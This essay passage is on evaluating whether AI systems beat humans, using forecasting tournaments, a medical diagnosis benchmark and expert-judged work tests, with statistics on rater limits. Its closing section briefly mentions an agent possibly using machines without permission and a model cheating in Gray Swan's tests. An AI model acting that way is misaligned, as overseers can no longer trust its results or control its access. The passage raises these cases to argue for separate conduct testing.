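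Superior performance is even harder to show for rare events. If a forecaster gives a disaster a 0.1% chance when the true chance is 1%, the error worsens their expected Brier score by only about 0.00008. A system could therefore have an excellent Brier score and still be badly wrong about the risks that matter most.

#### Professionals against bots in 2026

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, it compared a team of ten bots with the professionals on 99 questions and hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots could not copy them. It chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on these 99 could not help a bot get onto the team.

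Metaculus uses a head-to-head score instead of the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, this is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals gave it 73%, the bots score about −20. Zero means that the teams did equally well. The table shows the averages that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports.

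| Tournament | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals won the summer contest, but by so little that chance would produce a gap at least as large about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good. The teams may still differ in skill. The 95% confidence interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been noticeably worse or somewhat better.

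Neither tournament showed that bots forecast better than any human. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Adding more bots did not help the bot team. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08.

AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. On August 20, they held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). In September, they finished first and second, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026). This was the first time an AI had won. But winning a large contest usually takes some luck as well as skill, so the comparison between teams is better evidence of how bots generally perform against professionals.

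#### The dispute over ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. It planned to collect a new round in the fall.

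Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. In *Not So Fast*, it says it has not found language models to be as good as superforecasters in its client work, though it calls this a small sample. It also says the professionals lead on Metaculus "by a large margin", which was true in mid-2025 but not in 2026.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the current market price. A system could do well without any insight by copying that price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 entrants had scored worse than the price and that none had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of entrants. The superforecasters' median forecast and the leading AI system came closest. Their similar scores on these questions may partly reflect the market price that both received.

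By November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considered it settled that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions, and asked how far this success carries over to other kinds of questions. One example is a conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Nobody can score this forecast if the Democrats lose, and even if they win, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had lost. Evaluators also can't score forecasts about 2050 until then.

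### Cases with known answers

An evaluator who can't wait can use old cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 22, 2026) announced such a test of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, alongside a paper in *Science*. In MAI-DxO, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, suggesting diagnoses, choosing tests and challenging one another.

The test used 304 very hard cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the procedure:

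1. The doctor or AI system receives a short summary of the patient.
2. It asks questions and orders tests. A separate AI model holds the case file and reveals a finding only on request.
3. It commits to a diagnosis.
4. Another AI model compares this with the published diagnosis.

MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that doctors were right in 36% with textbooks and internet search and in 22% without them. On more typical cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

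This lead is too large to be due to chance. With 304 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the system's 83% is about 79% to 87%. The main doubts are about who took part and what the test measured.

The doctors were general practitioners and general internists, but in a real hospital specialists or teams usually handle such cases, a criticism 박 relays from TechCrunch. The study therefore shows that the system outperformed generalists on cases outside their usual work, not that it is better than every doctor, or even than the specialist each patient would have seen.

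The simulation also left out much of a doctor's job. Nobody had to notice that a patient looked frightened or decide whether to trust what the patient said. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the test did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at a Boston hospital to find out. The test cases had been published, so they may have been in the models' training data.

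According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), much of the improvement came from better underlying models, and Microsoft's panel of agents added to it. An evaluator would have to compare the panel with the same model working alone to know whether the panel was worth using.

Testing a system against known answers can show that it performs better than any human if those answers don't rest on human guesses. For example, a tissue sample may show which disease a patient had after every doctor got it wrong, and a system that had identified the disease from the earlier evidence would deserve full credit. If the answer key is only a specialist's opinion, the system is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with the specialist.

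### Asking experts which work is better

A legal memo or a marketing plan has no certificate and often no clear outcome, so evaluators ask experts to judge the work. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations. A professional and an AI model did the same task, and another expert from that occupation compared their work without being told which was which. Blinding prevents experts from marking work down because an AI produced it, unless its style reveals that.

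The best model in the original study matched or beat the professional in just under half the comparisons. A few months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. These numbers combine wins and ties, so a model that tied every comparison would score 100% without ever beating the professional.

The Remote Labor Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, sets a similar standard. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) took 240 real freelance projects and had people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. Even a perfect score would show only that an AI matched one professional on each project, when the best person in the field might have done much better.

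Suppose a system beats a typical professional 60% of the time, and the best person in the field does so 80% of the time. Those are odds of 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1. Under the Elo formula, dividing the second by the first gives the odds that the best person beats the system, which are about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance.

The 60% is itself uncertain if it comes from a small sample. For 60 wins in 100 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

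0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.10

The true win rate could therefore be from about 50%, which is no advantage, to about 70%. With 1,000 comparisons, the range would narrow to 57–63%. If a handful of experts with similar tastes make all the comparisons, the real uncertainty is larger.

#### When experts can't improve the answer

Another approach is to give experts the system's answer and see whether they can improve it. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *HealthBench*, a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors. Doctors who saw answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models wrote better ones, but those who saw answers from its April 2025 models did not improve on them.

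This suggests that these doctors could no longer improve the newer models' answers, at least in the time they had. But an AI model applied the scoring criteria, so an improvement that the criteria didn't cover did not raise the score. Doctors also don't normally write replies to a chatbot's users. And an expert may fail to improve an answer because they don't see what is wrong with it.

#### Ranking two systems that are both better than the judges

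Now suppose that system A's answer is really better than system B's in every pair, but the raters can see the difference in only a share d of the pairs. If they guess in the rest, A's expected win rate is

d + (1 − d)/2 = (1 + d)/2

The table shows roughly how many comparisons it would take to distinguish this rate from 50%.

| Pairs in which raters see the difference | A's expected win rate | Comparisons needed |
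|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 100 |
| 10% | 55% | 400 |
| 2% | 51% | 10,000 |
| None | 50% | No number is enough |

When raters can't tell which of two answers is better, they don't choose at random and may prefer the longer or more confident one. Suppose system A is better than system B, but raters see the difference in only 10% of pairs. In the rest, they choose B 60% of the time because its answers are longer. A then wins only 46% of comparisons, and collecting more of them makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

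Evaluators can sometimes avoid the problem by having systems compete. Few people can tell which of two leading chess programs evaluates a position better, but the programs can play each other, and anyone can read the score. Two forecasting systems can answer the same questions and be scored against the outcomes. Nobody has a comparable contest for two essays on how to reform a tax system.

### Excellence, reliability and conduct

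A system can be better than any human on average and still fail in ways a careful person would not, as KataGo did against the ring attack. Averages don't reveal such failures because they count every mistake equally. A diagnostic system that is right 80% of the time could make all its mistakes on minor illnesses, or it could regularly send heart attack patients home. To find out which, an evaluator has to examine the mistakes and search for rare ones.

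Even a perfect certificate covers only the result, not how the system produced it. The factors of RSA-896 are correct whether or not the agent that found them had permission to use the machines, and a valid proof may fail to credit the people whose ideas it uses. Evaluators need separate evidence about conduct, from logs and from tests that give the system a chance to misbehave. For example, an evaluator could not have worked out from Claude Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index alone how often it would cheat in Gray Swan's tests.
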